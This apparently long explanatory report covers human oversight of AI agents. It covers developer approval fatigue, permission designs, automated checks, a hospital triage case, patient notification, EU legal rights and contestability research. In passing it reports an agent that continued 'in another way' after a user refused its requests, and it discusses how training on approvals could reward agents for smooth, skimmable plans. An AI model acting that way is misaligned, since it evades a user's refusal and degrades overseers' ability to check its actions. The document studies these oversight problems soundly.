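Two surveys from 2026 suggest that experience and caution elsewhere don't protect people from approving actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review.

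Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were hardly better. The share was 61 percent among them and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent). This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line previews of changes to code, were more careful about approving four of the seven types of action.

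For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they paid attention at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

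These are self-reports and probably flattering, and neither survey used a representative sample. Still, 76.6 percent of the practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully than other requests. People seem to save their attention for actions that look risky, which works only if they can recognize the risk from the prompt.

### Fewer prompts, or rules set in advance

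Designers can reduce prompts by letting a model approve harmless actions, as auto mode does, or by letting people decide in advance which actions to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both methods with approval of every action.

The 113 participants had no software background. Each supervised a fictional assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and some follow-up work. The assistant took 18 actions, but the user's tasks required only 11. The other seven were overreach, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading the user's bank transactions.

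Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model approved eight required actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

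| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with the filter saw far fewer prompts but blocked slightly less overreach than those asked to approve every action. Removing harmless prompts didn't make them more careful with the rest. The task took only about two minutes, however, so fatigue had little time to develop. Fewer prompts might help more over a long working day.

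Participants who set rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than participants who were asked to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked less than the filter group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Using rules did not clearly save time, because participants had to spend time setting them.

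The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved 133 of the 199 prompts for overreach (67 percent), compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action and 46 percent in the filter group. Yan couldn't establish why the rate was higher with rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts.

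Yan also decided what counted as overreach. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and they may simply have wanted it. The results for the private information category are harder to explain that way. Every action in it was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they didn't know what the assistant would do later. But "ask" looks like a cautious middle option and leaves the decision to a moment when people often say yes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

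### Permissions with narrower limits

A standing permission is safer if it covers less. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, software that offers the user several scopes for each permission. If an agent asks to search a file in a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that file only or anywhere in the folder. ConLeash then checks where each later action's data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action does. An action within the permitted limits goes ahead without a prompt. If the agent tries to search the user's whole home folder or delete something, the software asks again.

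Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Always allow" and "Deny". They chose a standing permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of actions through without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash. The study shows that people will use limits if they can set them with one click. The sample was small, though, and the results don't show whether people chose good limits.

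The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash caught 278 of them and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Auto mode was designed to check whether an action is risky in itself, and deleting a local folder often isn't, while ConLeash checks whether the user's permission covered that folder. The comparison also uses ConLeash's own definition of a limit, which favours it. An agent could run both checks.

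Software can also predict what the user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an imagined assistant could share their data in various situations. A model trained on their answers predicted further decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy, and 94.4 percent for its high-confidence predictions. But the participants were answering questions about their preferences rather than responding to prompts throughout the day. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A model trained on users who approve 97 percent of prompts could learn mainly to approve.

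### Stating the consequence

A request can have an unacceptable result even when every part of it is acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file named "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent built the file from the full invoice rows.

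The researchers tested four versions of the prompt on 80 people, 20 per version. Each person decided on six safe and six unsafe requests. The first version had a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth connected the same facts as the third to show the consequence, which was that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and the agent would now send it to the auditor. It left out whether this broke the rule.

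| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones with the last version than with the first. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of safe ones fell by only six. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement helped more than the log, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points in its favor had a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The statement saved about five seconds compared with the log.

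Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, but they still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best version. A programmer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds would probably do worse. Careful prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take nearly an hour, so they are practical only if something else has already removed most of the routine prompts.

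The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues generate it from a record of what the agent did and which files it used, rather than from the agent's account, which may be as unreliable as the explanations that language models write for their verdicts. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the prompt doesn't mention the problem, and a reassuring prompt could be worse than one that shows only the command.

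Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action and how, because the command to delete a file may look the same whether the file has a backup or is the only copy. They also want people to be able to refuse more than a single command at a time. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusal. A prompt could offer two refusals, one for this command and one for any approach with the same effect. These proposals come from interviews and a survey, and the researchers haven't tested them as designs.

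### Should people approve routine actions at all?

The case for handing routine approvals to an automated check is that most prompts are about harmless actions, people soon stop reading them, and a check doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, even a considerably worse check than the one tested would have beaten the testers. Many users have in effect given up manual approval already, so for them the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some commands in advance. Most of these rules are so broad that they permit nearly anything.

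Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the same failures on the design of the agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight needs attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. When an agent does most of the work, people get less practice at all three, so they are badly prepared when something unusual happens. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

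They add that the problem could also harm the agents. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user feedback, and may count an approval as a success. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then examine the next plan even less closely. This could happen without developers intending it, if they measure approval without checking whether people reviewed the plan carefully.

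Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reading them takes the attention that users are already running out of, and no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. The third is that better-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make matters worse.

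Their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. Much of its evidence about declining skills comes from other kinds of automation, writing with chatbots, and people's own reports. They describe the training loop as a possibility. Anthropic's results fit their account of tired reviewers, but a drop within one session isn't evidence that people lose skills over months.

The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and clear limits on an agent's freedom. They differ on how automated approval affects the person who still supervises the agent. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the technician may not have looked at the agent for hours, and she has to judge the actions of an agent that has been blocked repeatedly. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, each routine approval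 that the check takes over leaves her slightly less prepared to do this. If they are wrong, the check has only saved her unnecessary work. Nobody has yet compared groups who supervise agents in these two ways for months.

### The prompts that remain

If automated checks take over routine approvals, the remaining prompts should cover what a check can't know, especially what the user wants. They should also give enough background for someone who hasn't been watching. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the hospital's patient records are one such system.

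Mitchell and colleagues' argument implies more work for the hospital. An agent could complete a logical unit of work before showing it, so that the technician reviews related changes together. At risky steps, the software could ask her what she expects to happen before it shows the agent's proposal. The hospital could schedule breaks, rotate the job and have her do some repairs without the agent. It could also plant an occasional test error, much as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt, and give her a break or more training if she misses it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

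Actions that nobody should ever take don't need a prompt. The hospital can block the deletion of readings that haven't reached a patient's record, instead of setting it to "ask" and leaving someone to decide each time. If it has no such rule, the prompt for device 7 could look like this.

| Part of the prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | "Reconnect device 7 to the patient records." |
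| What the agent wants to do | "Reset device 7 and clear its memory." |
| Consequence | "Erases 15 oxygen readings that never reached patients' records." |
| Can it be undone? | "No. There is no other copy." |
| Evidence | "Device log, 14:20: 15 readings not sent." |
| Choices | "Allow once", "Deny this command", "Deny anything that erases readings" |

The wording comes from a fixed template and the device's own log. There is no "Always allow" button, because the technician shouldn't be able to permanently allow something she can't undo. The third choice lets her stop the agent from trying another way to clear the memory, and lets the agent first copy the 15 readings into the records where they belong.

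## Telling affected people that something may be wrong

The 15 oxygen readings stuck in device 7 belong to patients who don't know that anything is missing. One of them is Karl Lind, the breathless man in seat 6. Unlike the charge nurse, he has no screen, training or controls. He may not know that software helps decide the order in which patients are seen, so if nobody calls his name for an hour, he will probably assume it's a busy evening.

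He also has more at stake. A false alarm takes two minutes of the nurse's time, but it could frighten him for the rest of the day, and a miss could damage his health. He can't check a warning against the records, though he will notice before anyone else if his breathing gets worse.

Sending him a copy of the nurse's warning would therefore be a mistake. "Rank 11 assumes a normal level (97%)" helps her decide what to do, but it could only worry him. A message to him should start from what he can do.

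### Three occasions for a message

| Occasion | Who sends it | How soon | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger now | The machine itself, or the nearest member of staff | Seconds or minutes | What to do |
| A decision made while a warning was active | The organisation that made the decision | With the decision, or before it takes effect | What is in doubt, and how to correct it |
| A fault found later | The organisation that dealt with the person | As soon as it knows who may need help | What happened, the possible effect, and what to do now |

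If a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless delivery vehicle just as its monitor detects a blocked camera, only the vehicle can warn her in time. She has had no training, so she needs a sound and a word such as "Stop". Giving the reason would only slow her down. The vehicle also shouldn't display "Safe to cross" when its monitor finds no fault, because the monitor doesn't check for cars coming the other way. "Stopping" is safer because it describes only what the vehicle itself is doing.

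In the waiting room, there is time to deliver the message in person. The nurse could tell Lind, "Your oxygen reading didn't reach our system, so I'm measuring it again." If every sensor is in use, she can still ask him to tell her right away if his breathing gets worse. A text message would be a poor substitute because he might not look at his phone.

A decision made under an active warning is different because the affected person may be able to supply what the system lacked. In the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, a tool warns the manager that the software may have transcribed an interview badly. If the manager rejects the applicant anyway, the rejection should mention the problem and give her a deadline for sending a new recording. It would be better if he listened to the interview before deciding, because then she wouldn't need a notice. But an organisation can postpone a decision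 only if waiting is harmless, so it shouldn't do this when a patient is short of breath.

Faults found later are the hardest to handle. Suppose device 7 dropped five readings a day for three weeks, and its memory holds only the last 15 of those 105, so the other 90 are lost. The technician copies those 15 into the patients' records, and the safety team reruns the ranking. Twelve patients keep roughly the same place, but staff should have called the other three sooner. Lind is one of the three, because in this version of the case nobody acted on the warning before a doctor saw him.

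The hospital should contact these patients, because they have never heard of the company that made the software. If the software was at fault, only that company can find the same fault at other hospitals, and each hospital then has to tell its own patients. Nobody should wait for a full explanation of the cause before making contact, because a patient who went home with a low oxygen level may need a phone call today.

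### What the law entitles people to

No EU law gives people a general right to see runtime warnings. The closest provision in the AI Act is Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the organisation based its decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

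The right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for emergency patient triage, but not those used as safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the right doesn't apply where another EU law already provides it.

Lawyers disagree about how much a decision must depend on the AI system for Article 86 to apply. The article requires only that the decision is based on the system's output, but the Act's introductory recitals refer to decisions based "mainly" on it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian government, argues that the article takes precedence because recitals aren't binding. On this reading, the article applies if the output played more than a minor part, even if a human made the whole decision. The triage queue would then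 probably qualify, because staff call patients roughly in the order the model gives.

They also set out what the explanation should cover. The system's role includes the stage at which the organisation used it, how far people could change the result, and whether they did so in this case. The "main elements" are less clearly defined. Hospes and colleagues suggest that the explanation should meet a higher standard when the possible harm is more serious, and that it should let the person assess the main steps and influences behind the decision.

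An honest account of whether staff used their power to change Lind's rank might have to mention the warning they didn't act on. But he could get this account only by asking for it after the decision, so the right to it wouldn't help him while he sat in seat 6.

The right also has no practical effect yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 86 applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems apply for Annex III only from 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) includes the European Commission's answer, given while the amendment was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has to provide the explanation before then. The final text kept the same structure. The exemption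 for systems already on the market also applies to this right.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people that they are subject to it without waiting for them to ask, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page. A sign at the reception desk might be enough to meet this duty, but it wouldn't tell people when the monitor was giving warnings. The duty also starts in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

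If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend the system's use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The hospital must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to someone's health. The article doesn't require it to tell the patient. The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Without them, nobody could work out whose readings device 7 dropped. If the safety team finds a fault after eight months, a hospital that kept the logs only for the minimum period may not know whom to contact.

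Data protection law already gives people a similar but narrower right to an explanation. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (Data Protection Report, 2025) explains that this right covers decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. In the leading case, a company's algorithm had rated a woman as too great a financial risk for a phone contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the aim is for her to understand which of her data the company used. The court added that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and that showing how different data would have changed the result may help.

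Lind probably can't use this right, because the charge nurse can change the order. The same court did rule in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so the right might apply in a department where nobody ever changes a rank. He can also request a copy of the personal data that the hospital holds about him, which may well include a stored warning with his name on it. But the hospital normally has a month to reply, and he would have to suspect a problem before he thought of asking.

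The United States has a more specific rule for credit. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be those the lender actually used, and "You did not reach the required score" isn't an acceptable one. The rule doesn't require the lender to tell her about a warning that its software may have misread her payslip.

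*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for EU guidelines to go further. It asks organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. One of its examples of harm is a medical examination delayed by a calculation error. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. On that view, the hospital should tell Lind about the ignored warning. But this is what a campaigning organisation would like the law to require. For now, the hospital has to decide for itself what to tell him.

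### A notice for the patient in seat 6

A usable notice covers what happened, the part the AI system played, what the organisation knows and doesn't know, how this may affect the recipient, what to do, and whom to contact and by when. The hospital's letter to Lind could read as follows (the names, dates and telephone number are invented).

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What happened | "You came to our emergency department on Tuesday 3 March because you were short of breath." |
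| The part AI played | "A computer program puts our patients in order of urgency, and staff can change that order. The program did not get your oxygen reading because a device failed. It assumed a normal level and put you 11th in line. Staff got a warning but did not measure your oxygen again in time." |
| What is known | "We have now found the missing reading, and it was low. With that reading, the program would have put you 3rd." |
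| Possible effect, and what is unknown | "You probably waited longer than you should have. We do not know whether the wait harmed you." |
| What to do, whom to contact and by when | "Please call Anna Berg, our patient safety nurse, on 555 0142 by Friday 13 March. She will book a free check-up with a doctor and answer your questions. You can also ask her for a review of what happened." |
| If it is urgent | "If you are short of breath now, call 112 straight away." |

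A common test of plain language, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The letter has 156 words, 13 sentences and about 216 syllables, which gives a reading grade of 5.4. Most eleven-year-olds could read it. In a first draft, a hospital might instead have written: "Due to a data-quality event affecting the algorithmic prioritisation system, your triage classification may potentially have been suboptimal." That sentence is at about grade 21, which is more years of education than most doctorates require.

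The formula only measures the length of words and sentences. It would give the same score if someone shuffled the words, and it can't detect a missing telephone number. The hospital can also give the letter to a few people who don't work there and ask them what went wrong, whether a computer was involved, whether Lind came to harm, and what he should do and by when. If anyone answers that he was harmed, or that he wasn't, the sentence about what the hospital doesn't know needs rewriting.

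The hospital's lawyers may want to delete the sentence about the warning because they fear it will invite a lawsuit. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to keep it. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but claims did not increase as lawyers might have predicted.

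### What recipients understand

Tests of notices about AI faults seem to be rare, so the best evidence comes from other official documents. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Some used the forms that American lenders had to provide at the time, and others used a form for the same loans that researchers had redesigned to be clear. People with the standard forms answered 61 percent of the questions correctly, and about half couldn't identify the loan amount. People with the redesigned form did much better, but still answered only 80 percent correctly.

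Good design can also make an explanation of an algorithm easier to follow. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admission decisions. People understood it better when they could change an applicant's details and see the result, and also when the display showed the algorithm's inner workings. The interactive version improved understanding more but took longer. Neither version changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

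The hospital could offer Lind something similar online, where he could change the oxygen level and see how his rank changes. This would be optional, because he needs the telephone number to act on the letter but doesn't need to understand how the model weighs his pulse.

Real notices often fail at this simpler task. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) examined 161 letters telling consumers about data breaches. The letters were long and required advanced reading skills. Many played down the chance that the recipient was affected, and buried the recommended steps in long paragraphs with little guidance on which to take first. The study did not test how people read the letters, but a worried reader would probably struggle to find out what to do.

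The word "might" is a particular problem because it can mean anything from a remote possibility to near certainty. The letter to Lind avoids the word by separating what the hospital knows (the reading was low) from what it doesn't know (whether the wait harmed him).

Many people never take in a notice. Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their data, and the participants had been unaware of 74 percent of the breaches. Some of the companies may never have written to them, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that a patient knows about a fault just because it sent a letter. Someone should telephone the three patients whom staff should have called sooner, and keep trying until they answer.

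### Early notice or needless alarm

The argument for early notice is that people can protect themselves only if they know about a problem. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different times at which American states adopted disclosure laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The effect is modest, and part of it may come from companies improving their security to avoid having to notify people.

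However, a false alarm can do lasting harm. In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed Danish women after breast cancer screening. Three years after doctors told them they didn't have cancer, women with a false alarm still reported worse effects than women with normal results on all 12 of the study's psychological and social measures. A letter about a place in a queue is much less frightening than a suspected cancer, so the effect would presumably be smaller. But the study suggests that telling people nothing was wrong may not undo all the harm.

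The strength of the signal matters for patients as it does for the nurse. Telling all 194 patients with weaker signals in a month would worry 179 of them for nothing. Unlike the nurse, they can't check the record and dismiss the message. Regular patients who got frequent notices would also learn to ignore them, much as people stop reading security warnings. Staff should therefore check a weak signal before they mention it to a patient.

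An immediate danger is an exception, because the person loses almost nothing by responding. A pedestrian who steps back for a false alarm loses a few seconds. The nurse can sensibly ask Lind to speak up if his breathing gets worse, even if his rank is right, and can do so without suggesting that anything has gone wrong.

Whether to tell someone about a fault found later depends on whether they can still benefit from knowing. Of the 15 patients whose readings the technician recovered, the 12 whose place hardly changed don't need a letter. The hospital can note the fault in their records and explain it if they ask. Some people would object that patients have a right to know about any error in their care. A hospital that accepts this could mention the fault at their next appointment, when someone can answer questions.

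The 90 patients whose readings are lost are a harder case. Staff should have called three of the 15 sooner. The same share of the 90 would be about 18 patients, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The hospital does better to start with the 90 records than with a general announcement. An announcement would be simple, but at 10,000 patients a month it would concern about 7,000 people, of whom only 105 had a reading that went missing. The hospital can phone those of the 90 who came in with breathing trouble or returned within a few days, and offer them a check-up. It can send the rest a short letter with Anna Berg's number. The letter should state plainly that the hospital doesn't know what their oxygen level was and has found no sign that they came to harm.

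## Giving people the means to contest a decision

The hospital wrote to Karl Lind because it found its own mistake. Otherwise, he would have had to discover it himself and persuade someone to correct it. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have someone review and correct it.

Contesting a decision is different from understanding it, and also from recourse, which means getting a better outcome later by changing one's own circumstances. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. "Your debts are too high for your income" helps her understand the refusal. "Pay off $5,000 and we will approve the loan" offers her recourse. Neither helps if the debts belong to another woman with the same name. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the bank's record, show that it is wrong and have the bank decide again.

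The same problem can occur in the emergency department. A woman arrives feeling faint, and nobody records her blood pressure. The model assumes a typical value of 125 and ranks her sixteenth. The software tells her, "Your score would rise if your blood pressure were lower." This may describe the model accurately, but it is absurd as advice, because she shouldn't lower her blood pressure to see a doctor sooner. It also doesn't help her challenge her rank, because it implies that the hospital knows her blood pressure and gives her no figure to compare with her own. The message "Blood pressure not recorded, 125 assumed" would give her a reason to ask for a measurement. If the result is 85, her rank was probably too low, and if it is 125, her rank stays the same but is now based on a measured value.

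### When a decision is open to challenge

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability formally. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose the hospital wants to call early every patient who would otherwise get worse while waiting, and does so if the risk is above 20 percent. The definitions compare three things:

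truth: y = 1 if the patient would get worse, otherwise 0

decision the facts support: 1 (call early) if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

The true information about the patient is x, and the information on file is x̃. The true risk is p, the model's estimate is p̂, and the threshold τ is 20 percent. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the truth, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision the facts support.

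Suppose the model estimates Lind's risk at 3 percent with the assumed oxygen level of 97 percent, and at 37 percent with his real level of 88 percent. If the model is accurate, the decision to leave him waiting is epistemically contestable even if he stayed well, because the hospital took a risk that it had decided not to take.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several common explanations can't establish that a contested decision was wrong. A counterfactual might show a refused loan applicant that the bank would have approved someone almost identical. If both people deserve the same decision, one decision is wrong, but it could be the approval. Similar people can also deserve different decisions, such as applicants aged 17 and 18. LIME, a method that estimates how each feature pushes a prediction up or down, might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval.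 That suggests the model's risk estimate is wrong for some similar application, but the refusal may still be right.

They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest, as in Lind's case, is evidence that the decision used wrong information and that correcting it would change the decision. This argument assumes that the model is right when its data are right, which the hospital can't easily deny without casting doubt on its own model.

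Overruling evidence is information that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, she could show her drafts and handwritten notes. Lind could point to the triage nurse's note that he couldn't finish a sentence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly. Real reviewers don't use information perfectly, so a persuasive but irrelevant story could still make a decision worse.

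The third kind, predictive multiplicity, occurs when equally good models give different results for the same person. If 70 of 100 such models would refuse a loan and 30 would approve it, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. That seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it, since most of the models would still refuse the loan. Predictive multiplicity also wouldn't help Lind, because all 100 models would receive the same assumed oxygen level and might well all give the result that he could wait. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the information on file is correct.

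### What a counterfactual can support

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. They require enough evidence to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. They ask when a counterfactual explanation provides enough evidence for a review.

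In one real case, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get service jobs after taking personality tests. His complaint depends on the counterfactual that he would have been offered an interview if he had scored better. He also has to show that his illness lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs helped show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant might have none. By contrast, the counterfactual "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough by itself to support a complaint.

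This appears to contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, but they ask whether a decision is factually wrong and leave discrimination aside. A decision that depends on race can be unacceptable even if the prediction is accurate. Huang and Grote also require less evidence, only enough for a review.

In an invented case, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual explanation "If you weren't vegan, your predicted risk would not be high" shows that the model relied on a pattern that doesn't fit him. He can use the explanation to contest the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to recognize this.

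Aisha, another invented example, can't get a mortgage because the bank's record overstates her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it mentions that ratio and she knows her own figure. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The same goes for the woman with no recorded blood pressure.

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and which ones are useful depends on the person's purpose. Someone seeking recourse needs counterfactuals about features she can change, such as savings, while someone challenging the decision often needs ones about features she can't easily change, such as race or age. An organisation could therefore hide a problem by choosing a counterfactual that is true but harmless.

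A model might reject a black woman whom it would accept only if she were both white and a man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this discrimination, so finding it requires testing combinations of changes. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which makes 3 for two features and 63 for six, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about her habits, because she may not realise which facts matter. They acknowledge the cost and don't claim this is the only solution. Their account assumes a fully automated decision. In Lind's case, staff could have changed his rank, so he also needs to know what they did.

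### A right to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need legal rights to evidence as well as explanations. A person may receive no reason for a decision, or a reason she can't check. Even if she has evidence, there may be nowhere to take it, no standard for judging it, or no correction if she wins. Most explanation rules address only the lack of a reason.

Stewart wants people to be able to verify the data, compare their treatment with that of others and test the system with altered inputs. In an invented example, Maria, aged 58, gets a score of 0.42 from hiring software that requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must then justify the difference, but she doesn't automatically win. This test lets Maria choose what to change, unlike an ordinary counterfactual explanation. She must use the same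 version of the model that rejected her.

To support the argument, Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without access in 1 of 11. Challengers with access succeeded about equally often whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none.

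These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may take only strong cases, and judges may grant access more readily in them. One person classified all the cases and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which makes a strong case look like one with access. One table lists 11 finished cases without access, and another lists 13. Six challengers fully examined online platforms' algorithms and still lost, because American law shields the platforms from liability.

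The stronger argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that a person who can't see what the hospital recorded about her can't show that it is wrong, however good her case is. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already give people a right to such evidence, but that this right, like the law's right to an explanation, covers only automated decisions.

### What belongs in the file

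The hospital could put the evidence for each challenge into one file. Lind's might contain the following.

| What a challenger needs | In Lind's file |
|---|---|
| The inputs used, and where each came from | "Age 44. Pulse 96, measured. Oxygen level not recorded, 97% assumed." |
| The rule or standard | "Patients with breathing trouble need an oxygen reading within 10 minutes of arrival." |
| Any warning active at the time | "14:12: Oxygen reading missing, rank may be too low." |
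| Who reviewed it, and what they did | "Sent to charge nurse 14:12. Not opened. No new reading before a doctor saw the patient at 15:25." |
| Comparable cases, where privacy allows | "Last month, 36 of 40 breathless patients with a measured level of 86 to 90% ranked in the top five." |

The last row uses a group because details of a single patient could identify him. If the group has only two or three people, the hospital should let an independent reviewer see the records and report only the conclusion.

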